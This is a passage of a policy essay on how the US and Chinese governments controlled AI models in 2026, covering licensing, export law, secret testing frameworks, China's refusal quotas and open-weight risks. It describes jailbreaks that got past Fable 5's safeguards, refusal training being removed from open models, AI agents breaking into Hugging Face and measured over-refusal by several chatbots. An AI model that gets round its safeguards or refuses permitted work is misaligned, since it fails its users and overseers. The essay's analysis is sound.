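Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could all identify the flaws that Fable 5 had found. At least eight models could write the one exploit, including Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap Anthropic model. If these results are right, this jailbreak added almost no risk. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a commercial interest in getting its product back on the market, but anyone with the Amazon report could check the results because most of the models were generally available.

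These tests don't fully resolve what officials may have feared. Only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. When someone gets past part of them within three days, it is reasonable to ask how long the rest will last. Anthropic could point out that outside testers, including the US government, had helped attack the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

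### What changed before the controls ended

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. If exactly 1 percent of attempts got through, each independently of the others, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Anthropic said the few answers that got through were not detailed enough to help an attacker, and it also monitors use so that it can stop people who persist. The classifier also flagged harmless programming requests more often and sent them to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* records that some users soon complained that the model was weaker and refused basic biology questions.

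The Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the safeguards from before and after this change. Anthropic says CAISI agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. That assessment fits poorly with a worldwide ban, though CAISI may have reached it only after the letter.

Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with its engineers available during the tests. It said it would tell the government about serious jailbreaks, share its threat reports before publication, and supply computing power for government testing and research. Some of this extended work that had begun nearly two years earlier. But Anthropic made these promises while negotiating with the government over its best models, so outsiders can't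 tell how much it would have offered voluntarily.

The company also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort an attack then takes, and how easily others could find the technique. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. A scale written by the largest companies could become the kind of "best practice" that Dickinson distrusts, but officials and companies had no agreed scale on 12 June.

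On 26 June Lutnick allowed organisations on an approved list to use Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, which has fewer safeguards, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. This makes sense if officials trusted a vetted list of users more than filters. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, in which he reported "significant progress" and said that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without elaborating.

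On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. He wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). "Alignment" here could mean a repaired filter or something much broader.

### Was access an export?

Lutnick's letter was a type of notice that the Commerce Department can use to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence. He cited two provisions. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second is a regulation covering items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter covered foreigners of every nationality, so a programmer in Canada lost access too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access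 to Fable an Export?* finds the second provision an odd choice for such a broad restriction.

The larger doubt is whether Anthropic exported anything. Fable 5's users receive answers to their questions, but not the model's weights or source code. For years the export-control bureau had held that using software on someone else's computer is not an export. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown cites three official opinions to this effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on the bureau's website. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the bureau lacked that power.

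The government could reply that access gives away the technology through distillation, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of copying its models this way. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds by comparing chatbots to ordinary software. Programmers can, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. If the possibility of laborious copying doesn't make sharing that software an export, it is hard to see why it should make access to a chatbot one.

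The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and named no such item. Mayer Brown, which raises most of these doubts, still accepts that the public record gave officials a factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence.

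Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The government lifted the controls a week later. Officials also changed course in the hydrogen bomb case and in Bernstein's case about encryption software, and both times they kept their powers without a final ruling on them. A court may decide that it has no reason to rule on this ban, which ended after 18 days.

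### GPT-5.6 and the partner lists

OpenAI received a government request rather than a letter. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6 but gave it only to a small group of partners. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government about the partners' participation, while PYMNTS, a business news site, described them as partners "approved by the administration". According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

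No published rule required OpenAI to wait those 12 days, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two best models. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the process in the June order. His statement comes close to saying that the process is voluntary but developers should expect consequences if they decline to take part.

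Government influence then extended from launch dates to customer lists. On 17 July CNBC reported, from two unnamed sources, that the administration was using a programme called Gold Eagle to dictate who could use restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Constantin's (2026) summary of the report in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the companies' partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak now required government approval, while the White House insisted that participation was voluntary. The June order provided for officials to help choose trusted partners, but it does not mention the veto that CNBC's sources described.

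### The framework nobody may read

In early August, the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time. It would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The AI Now Institute later carried an account naming Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies allowed to know the details.

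This gives large companies an advantage even if every rule in the framework is sensible. A developer that knows which abilities trigger a review can plan its tests, launch date and contracts accordingly. A start-up has to guess, and investors may hesitate to fund a model that the government might hold back. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had mostly been unable to preview the framework and that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted it published. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework excludes open models, so the harm to open-source developers may be smaller, but they can't read the text to see where that exemption ends.

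The public learned of most of the government's decisions from someone other than the government:

| Decision | Date in 2026 | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | 2 June | The White House published it |
| Licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June | Anthropic announced it, and Bloomberg published the letter four days later |
| Limited launch of GPT-5.6 | 26 June | OpenAI announced it |
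| Approval of partner lists | July | CNBC reported it from unnamed sources |
| Testing framework | August | The White House announced that it existed, but not what was in it |

The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped a company from sharing a model with a foreign government. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had tested both Mythos Preview and Fable 5's safeguards.

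### The case for intervention

A company can test what its model does, but it cannot see which foreign agencies are trying to obtain such a tool or what they plan to attack. Officials may know this from intelligence they cannot share. Companies also have a conflict of interest. Anthropic designed Fable 5's safeguards, judged them good enough and stood to earn money from the release, while other people would have been harmed if the company had been wrong.

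A private letter can be issued faster than a published rule and can keep details confidential. A new regulation can take months, while an attacker with a working jailbreak may need only hours. Explaining the jailbreak publicly would have taught it to everyone, which is an ordinary information hazard. Classifying the benchmark can be justified on similar grounds, because if the exact tasks were known, developers could train a model to fail them and adversaries could work out which attacks worry the NSA most.

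Critics of the June letter mostly accept that the government needs some power of this kind. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, has written that the executive may need to act against a dangerous model, and it concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure and court review.

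Secret intelligence is a weaker justification for the Fable letter than for intervention in general. Kessler testified that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to approve it. The Defense, State and Energy Departments, which review ordinary applications for export licences, therefore had no formal chance to contribute what they knew or to object. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had done no preparatory work and hired no experts, and that the result was an "almost vibes-based system". Khan served a Democratic administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with friends in the Trump administration, published much the same criticism. *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval.

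The government could also keep its test questions secret while publishing who decides, how long a review may last, what evidence the developer can see and how the developer can object. Publishing these procedures wouldn't help hackers. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that the NSA and two civilian agencies issued in October for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' controls. The agencies can therefore publish guidance on dangerous models when they choose to.

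### Favour and punishment

Mark and Scher wanted any licensing system to include safeguards such as quick decisions and a published standard. The 2026 arrangements offered fairly quick decisions but no published standard. The June order also provides no appeal against the NSA director's decisions, and its final section states that it creates no right enforceable against the government.

Without a standard, outsiders can't tell whether the government based a decision on a model's danger or on who its friends and enemies are. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who secretly gives the newest model to his own party's election campaign but not the other party's, or who delays one company's model while approving one from a competitor his family has invested in. It offers no evidence that either has happened. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee,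 objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone.

Anthropic had particular reason to worry about punishment, because it had been in a dispute with the Pentagon since February. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. When negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, under two laws. It barred Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's supply chain, including its contractors' work.

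Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results. In August a federal court in California struck one down as unlawful and as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one.

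The difference lay largely in the statutes. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Washington judges did not dispute the finding that Anthropic had acted without bad motives, but held that the law before them required only a reasonable judgement that the product was risky. They relied partly on Claude's refusal to help some researchers at a government agency, and partly on Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought this law too required a bad motive.

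An army has good reason to avoid a tool whose supplier can decide which orders it will carry out. But the Pentagon could have addressed this concern by buying from another supplier. The designation goes further because it also binds contractors. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, called the ruling troubling and warned of uncertainty for contractors.

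Seventeen former national security officials, who served under both parties, asked the court to reconsider. They noted that Hegseth had announced his decision four days before formally making it, and called "conclusion first and justification later" the mark of a pretext. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* also reports that they argued companies will stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

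Parts of the government wanted Anthropic's models anyway. Intelligence agencies reportedly used Mythos, and the former officials pointed to the Pentagon's continuing interest in it. On 5 June, a week before the Fable letter, Trump directed national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff.

Given this history, critics understandably saw the Fable letter as another punishment, but the evidence is mixed. The administration also delayed GPT-5.6, although OpenAI had signed a contract to provide AI for the Pentagon's classified systems. It lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks, once the company had changed its safeguards, and a government seeking revenge could have kept them longer. But it threatened Anthropic with prosecution after the company had launched its model, whereas it made a polite request to OpenAI before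 launch. Timing may explain part of that difference, since OpenAI already knew what could happen to a company that went ahead.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case in October, and on 18 November the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). On 3 December Anthropic and five other companies met administration officials to set dates for the auditors and internal controls the companies had promised in a White House accord (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

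## China's security rules for chatbots

China publishes its test for chatbots, including the share of questions a model must refuse, whereas the US government would not publish the framework it used to test AI models in 2026. The Chinese test covers much more than hacking and weapons. Chinese officials use the word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, for protecting the political order as well as users.

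### The 2023 measures and the filing

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023 and remain the basic rules. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A university or company that builds a model without offering it to the public is exempt.

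Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". It bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. It also requires providers to prevent discrimination and to respect privacy, copyright and users' health. A provider is legally responsible for what its chatbot writes, as if the provider had produced the content itself. A provider that finds someone using its chatbot for illegal activities must act against the user, keep the records and report to the authorities.

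Any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. This is officially a filing, but Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* treats it as government approval because a company must complete it before launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had completed the process, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The regulator also checks services after launch. It reported that, during a 2025 campaign, the developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies got better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

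The regulator can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, before the rules existed. Chinese developers therefore face little foreign competition at home, though they carry a heavy regulatory burden.

### How a chatbot passes the test

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets out the details of the assessment. It has been in force since 1 November 2025. It is formally a recommended standard, but according to its introduction, it supports the filing process.

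A company preparing to launch a chatbot starts with its training data. It samples each source and rejects any in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", then filters the rest. It also compiles at least 10,000 banned keywords and updates the list every week. Finally, it tests the model on three banks of questions, which it must update every month:

| What the questions test | Size of the bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
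|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of 31 listed risks | 2,000 or more | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers |
| Whether the model refuses what it should | 500 or more | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers what it should | 500 or more | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The model must therefore refuse at least 285 of 300 sampled forbidden questions and no more than 15 of 300 sampled permitted ones. The second limit prevents a developer from passing with a chatbot that avoids politics altogether, because the permitted questions must include some about China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs". The model's answers must still be free of the listed risks.

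The standard contains no sample questions, so whoever runs the assessment, normally the provider, has to write them and decide where criticism becomes subversion. The two refusal tests allow the same share of mistakes, but a needless refusal annoys a customer, while a forbidden answer can lead to an order to suspend the service. A cautious company will therefore refuse more than the standard requires, as long as needless refusals stay under the 5 percent limit on the questions it wrote itself.

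DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped draft the standard, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Large companies can more easily afford the keyword lists, question banks and human reviewers, so they had a commercial reason to accept a demanding test. But many of the drafters compete with one another, and some are fairly small. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the standard, finds it unclear whether officials can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

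### Protecting users and protecting the state

Most of the 31 risks would look familiar to a regulator in Europe or America:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets |
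| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, breaches of privacy |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Badly wrong or useless answers about medicine or finance |

Only three of the 31 items are mainly about protecting the state: inciting subversion, endangering national security or the national image, and inciting separatism or undermining social stability. Many countries ban incitement to violent revolt, but few democracies would treat harm to the national image as a safety problem. Two other items in the first group, false and harmful information and "other content prohibited by laws", are so vague that officials can apply them to almost anything.

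The test gives political risks more weight than their number suggests. The bank of forbidden questions only has to cover the first two groups of risks, and the company needs at least 200 keywords for each risk in the first group, compared with 100 in the second.

Other parts of the standard serve users. Providers must let users opt out of having their conversations used for training, in no more than four clicks if the option is in a menu. Services suitable for children must let guardians limit how long children use them. The standard also requires providers to monitor what people type and to suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy content. This monitoring could stop a fraudster, but it also discourages a student from asking about a banned protest.

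Newer rules also combine the two purposes. China's rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents. In a December 2025 draft, the regulator proposed that providers remind users they are talking to a machine, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use and have a person take over if a user threatens suicide. The draft also banned content that endangers national security or harms the nation's honour.

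The government says the 2023 measures are meant to promote the healthy development of generative AI, preserve national security and the public interest, and protect citizens' rights. It promises to give equal weight to development and security, and the exemption for research fits that promise. The worry about false information is reasonable, since one popular chatbot could repeat a rumour about an epidemic or a failing bank to millions of people. The case for restricting peaceful criticism is weaker. Like unlicensed printing under Charles II, such criticism may threaten a government without threatening the public.

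### What models refuse

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, usually 100 times each. They took the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, posts that Chinese censors had removed and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. In Chinese, BaiChuan's model refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek's 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The five American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time. On 30 less sensitive questions about Chinese politics, the gap was much smaller.

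Some answers were worse than a refusal, which users can at least recognise. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons, and someone who has never heard of Liu may believe it. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models the researchers checked. DeepSeek also refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because of a nearby inscription praising Mao Zedong.

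Pan and Xu compared different companies' models, which differ in many ways besides nationality. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, avoided much of this problem by varying the request instead. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government, so the same petition might concern Beijing, Washington or an invented town. In English, four Chinese models refused 86 percent of the requests about China, 24 percent of those about a foreign democracy and 28.5 percent of those about a fictional place. Kimi, for example, helped organise a petition in a Canadian city but not the same petition in a Chinese one.

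The Chinese models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion. They refused 54 percent of requests to organise support *for* the government, compared with 24 percent of requests to express such support. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that might lead people to act together. The models distinguished less sharply than those censors, refusing 42 percent of requests that involved criticising a government but not organising anyone.

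The four American models in the experiment refused 23 percent of the requests about China and almost none of the others. Chinese regulation cannot easily explain that, though caution about the safety of users in China might. The researchers also compared political requests with equally harmful non-political ones. The Chinese models seemed to single out politics more than the American ones did, but the difference was not statistically significant and disappeared when the researchers excluded two of the American models. The evidence that Chinese models treat China differently is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they are stricter about politics in general.

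### Training data or deliberate filtering

A model can avoid a subject because its developer trained it to refuse, because a separate filter blocks the answer, or because its training text contained little except the official version. The official version is common in Chinese text online. For *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a large public collection of training text for passages that matched articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64 percent of the Chinese-language part and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12 percent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the material.

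To test whether such text changes a model, Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2, an open-weight American model, further on it. After 6,400 scripted articles, nearly 80 percent of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects and ordinary Chinese web pages had a similar but weaker effect. Foreign commercial models show a similar slant. In a blind comparison, raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than the English one 75.3 percent of the time. The researchers think this influence on foreign models has so far been unintentional.

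Training data can therefore explain why a model praises the government, but it does not explain most of the refusals. American models also learn from Chinese web pages, yet they rarely refused Pan and Xu's questions. Every model that Pan and Xu tested in both languages refused more often in Chinese, as one would expect if the training text mattered, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American developers' models. Ignorance is not a good explanation either. Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese models to classify the requests instead of helping with them. Three completed the task, and 95 percent of the time they correctly classified criticism as harmless to public order, in the sense that it did not organise anyone.

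This evidence points to deliberate restriction, but it does not prove that the 2023 measures caused it. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was the only one released before the measures took effect. That is consistent with the measures being the cause, but ChatGLM also came from a university, which may have had other priorities. Training data and regulation are also not fully separate explanations, because the standard requires companies to remove forbidden material before training. A model trained without any material about a protest cannot describe it, even if someone later removes every filter.

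Counting refusals also misses part of the effect. Liu and colleagues found that 23 percent of answers to requests in Chinese avoided the request without refusing it, for example by recommending official channels, compared with 2 percent in English. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested nine models that work with both images and text. When the question was in Chinese, all nine, including those from outside China, framed their answers more in line with the Chinese state, by 3 to 26 percentage points, but they did not refuse more often overall. Answering this way would help a model comply with rules that require it to discuss China's political system without harming the national image.

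### The US evaluation of DeepSeek

In September 2025 the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE Project's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. CAISI is part of NIST, the institute that had defended the Clipper chip. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. NIST later found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English.

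The Commerce Department was not a neutral examiner. President Trump's AI Action Plan had called for the evaluation, the department promotes American technology abroad, and DeepSeek gives away models that compete with American ones. The report described Chinese models as "adversary AI" (South China Morning Post, *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*, 2025). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called relying on them "dangerous and shortsighted" (Ticong, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, 2025).

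The finding about censorship is still credible, because university researchers using different methods found similar results. The researchers did not test Lutnick's broader conclusion. A model that gives false answers about Liu Xiaobo is a poor choice for a history teacher, but its censorship matters little to a company that uses it to sort invoices. The centre's separate finding that DeepSeek's models were less secure against attack matters more to that company, which should look for independent tests of that finding as well.

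### The American order on "woke AI"

The US government has also set political conditions for chatbots. In July 2025 Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It singled out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideology that distorts models. As in China, officials decide which political slant counts as a defect, and "neutral" is about as hard to define as "social stability". But the order applies only to what the government buys. A company can sell a model that fails the test to everyone else, needs no approval to launch it, and does not have to report its users' opinions. The order says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. It could still affect ordinary users if a company decides that making one version for all customers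 is cheaper than making two, as some software makers did under the encryption export rules.

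## Restrictions on open-weight models

Chinese companies must get official clearance before they launch a chatbot in China, but several let anyone in the world download their models. These models are called open-weight because their developers publish the weights, or trained parameters. They have become the main cheap alternative to the paid services of OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2026 both companies warned US officials about the risks of powerful open models, and critics accused them of trying to eliminate competition.

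### Why nobody can recall a release

A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, close a criminal's account, fix a safeguard or withdraw the model. Anthropic could fix Fable 5's safeguards after Amazon's report, but if it had published the weights, anyone with a copy could have ignored the fix.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes this loss of control as permanent. A developer can train an open model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can train the refusals away. Catherine Flick, a professor of technology ethics, explains in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that this gives the model no new abilities and only makes it answer questions it would have declined. For one leading Chinese model, it costs a few thousand dollars of computing,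 according to a report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China (2026). AISI's testers didn't need to retrain DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It occasionally refused one of their hacking tasks, so they asked again until it agreed.

An open developer therefore has to take its precautions before release. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that approved security partners tested the model during the delay and that Z.ai then published it under a permissive licence. This staged release had only one step, and Z.ai could do nothing about misuse once the weights were public.

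### What users gain

The same loss of control protects users from their suppliers. A shutdown like that of Fable 5 in June cannot affect a company that runs a downloaded model, because neither the developer nor a government can switch off a copy on someone else's computer. The company can also keep its customers' records on its own machines and retrain the model on its own data. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built its own model on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot.

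Open models are also cheap. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. AISI's comparison is more useful because it measured the cost of completing the same hacking tasks. At advertised prices, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The older Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents.

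In August 2026, open models received 60 percent of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Most of these open models were Chinese. OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most to try different models, so the figure may exaggerate the open models' share. But it leaves out every company that runs a model on its own computers.

Researchers need open models for work that closed ones don't allow, such as examining a model's internal calculations or repeating an experiment on exactly the same version years later. Anthropic secretly weakened Fable 5's answers, which nobody can do to a copy that a researcher runs herself. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

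### How far behind open models are

AISI gave GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks to attack. It then looked for older closed models with similar results. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collects similar estimates for general ability and cybersecurity.

| What was compared | Open model | How far it trailed closed models |
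|---|---|---|
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Cybersecurity index (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | The best open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |

AISI had earlier found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking ability seems to have narrowed. AISI puts less weight on the network attack results because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

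The true gap in general ability may be wider than four months. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones that developers cannot train for and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting can lower their scores.

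An average lag is also a poor guide to when open models will match a particular breakthrough. AISI warned that its results could not predict how soon open models would catch up with Mythos Preview. In September an American developer, unnamed in the House report's foreword, said that GLM-5.3 could already build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.3 is level with the closed models of early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos. Both findings could be right, since a model can be better at writing exploits than at other kinds of hacking, but the developer may compete with Z.ai.

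### How much danger they add

The marginal risk of an open model depends on what criminals could do without it. They can pay for a more capable closed model, but its safeguards may block them and its developer may report them. An open model can therefore add to the danger even if it is weaker. When British and American government testing centres examined Kimi K3, another Moonshot model, its safeguards blocked none of the offensive work. But the model scored only 32 percent on a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, according to NIST. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the leading American models' average as 76.2 percent.

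Epoch published a more concrete result in October. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox security fixes before users receive the update, which gives attackers a short time to work out what was wrong. Epoch had GLM-5.3 study such fixes, and it produced working exploits for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each. Skilled attackers could already do this by hand, so the added danger is that many more people can now afford it. Mozilla could reduce that danger by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering the update, which would also protect users from human experts and closed models.

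The House report also describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is stronger evidence of harm than a laboratory test, but it doesn't show that the attacker would have failed with other tools.

Defenders use open models too. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes a reply from Papadatos of SaferAI, a group that assesses AI risks. He said a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot.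 The flaws that Claude models found have been slow to get fixed, which supports his point.

### The same few months

Suppose open models trail closed ones by four months. Programmers then have four months to repair the flaws a new closed model can find before criminals can download a model that finds them too. The closed model's owner has the same four months to charge high prices before customers can get similar performance for much less. A restriction that extended the lag to eight months would give both the programmers and the owner twice as long.

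A company that fears criminals and a company that fears only cheaper competitors therefore have the same reason to ask for a restriction, and both worry more as the gap narrows. Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the timing of American companies' calls to slow AI development was very suspicious, though she also thinks they have real safety concerns. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, also believes many of these concerns are genuine, but he doesn't want governments to let the companies "form a safety cartel".

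### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026, news reports suggested that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models. On 24 July, Microsoft and other companies published an open letter defending open weights. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* preserves the first version, whose 25 signatories included Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories.

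The joint statement *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published in full, accepts that developers lose control of released weights, but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. The signatories also thought that open models encourage competition and keep customers from depending on a single supplier, and they asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions".

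Many of the signatories profit from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and Hugging Face distributes the weights. DoorDash uses Chinese models in its delivery business, and SpaceX owns Anysphere. Cheap models help all of these companies, but most users want low prices too. The companies' interest in low prices is a weaker guide to safety, since a chip maker earns the same whether a customer runs a dangerous model or a harmless one.

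OpenAI and Google had less obvious reasons to sign, because they mostly sell closed models. But signing demands little of a company, and The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports claims that OpenAI was still lobbying against open weights. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, publicly warned in August about open models with strong hacking skills. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework to test new models quickly. OpenAI has not said what that framework would require of developers of open models, so its position is compatible with almost any rule.

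### Amodei's reply

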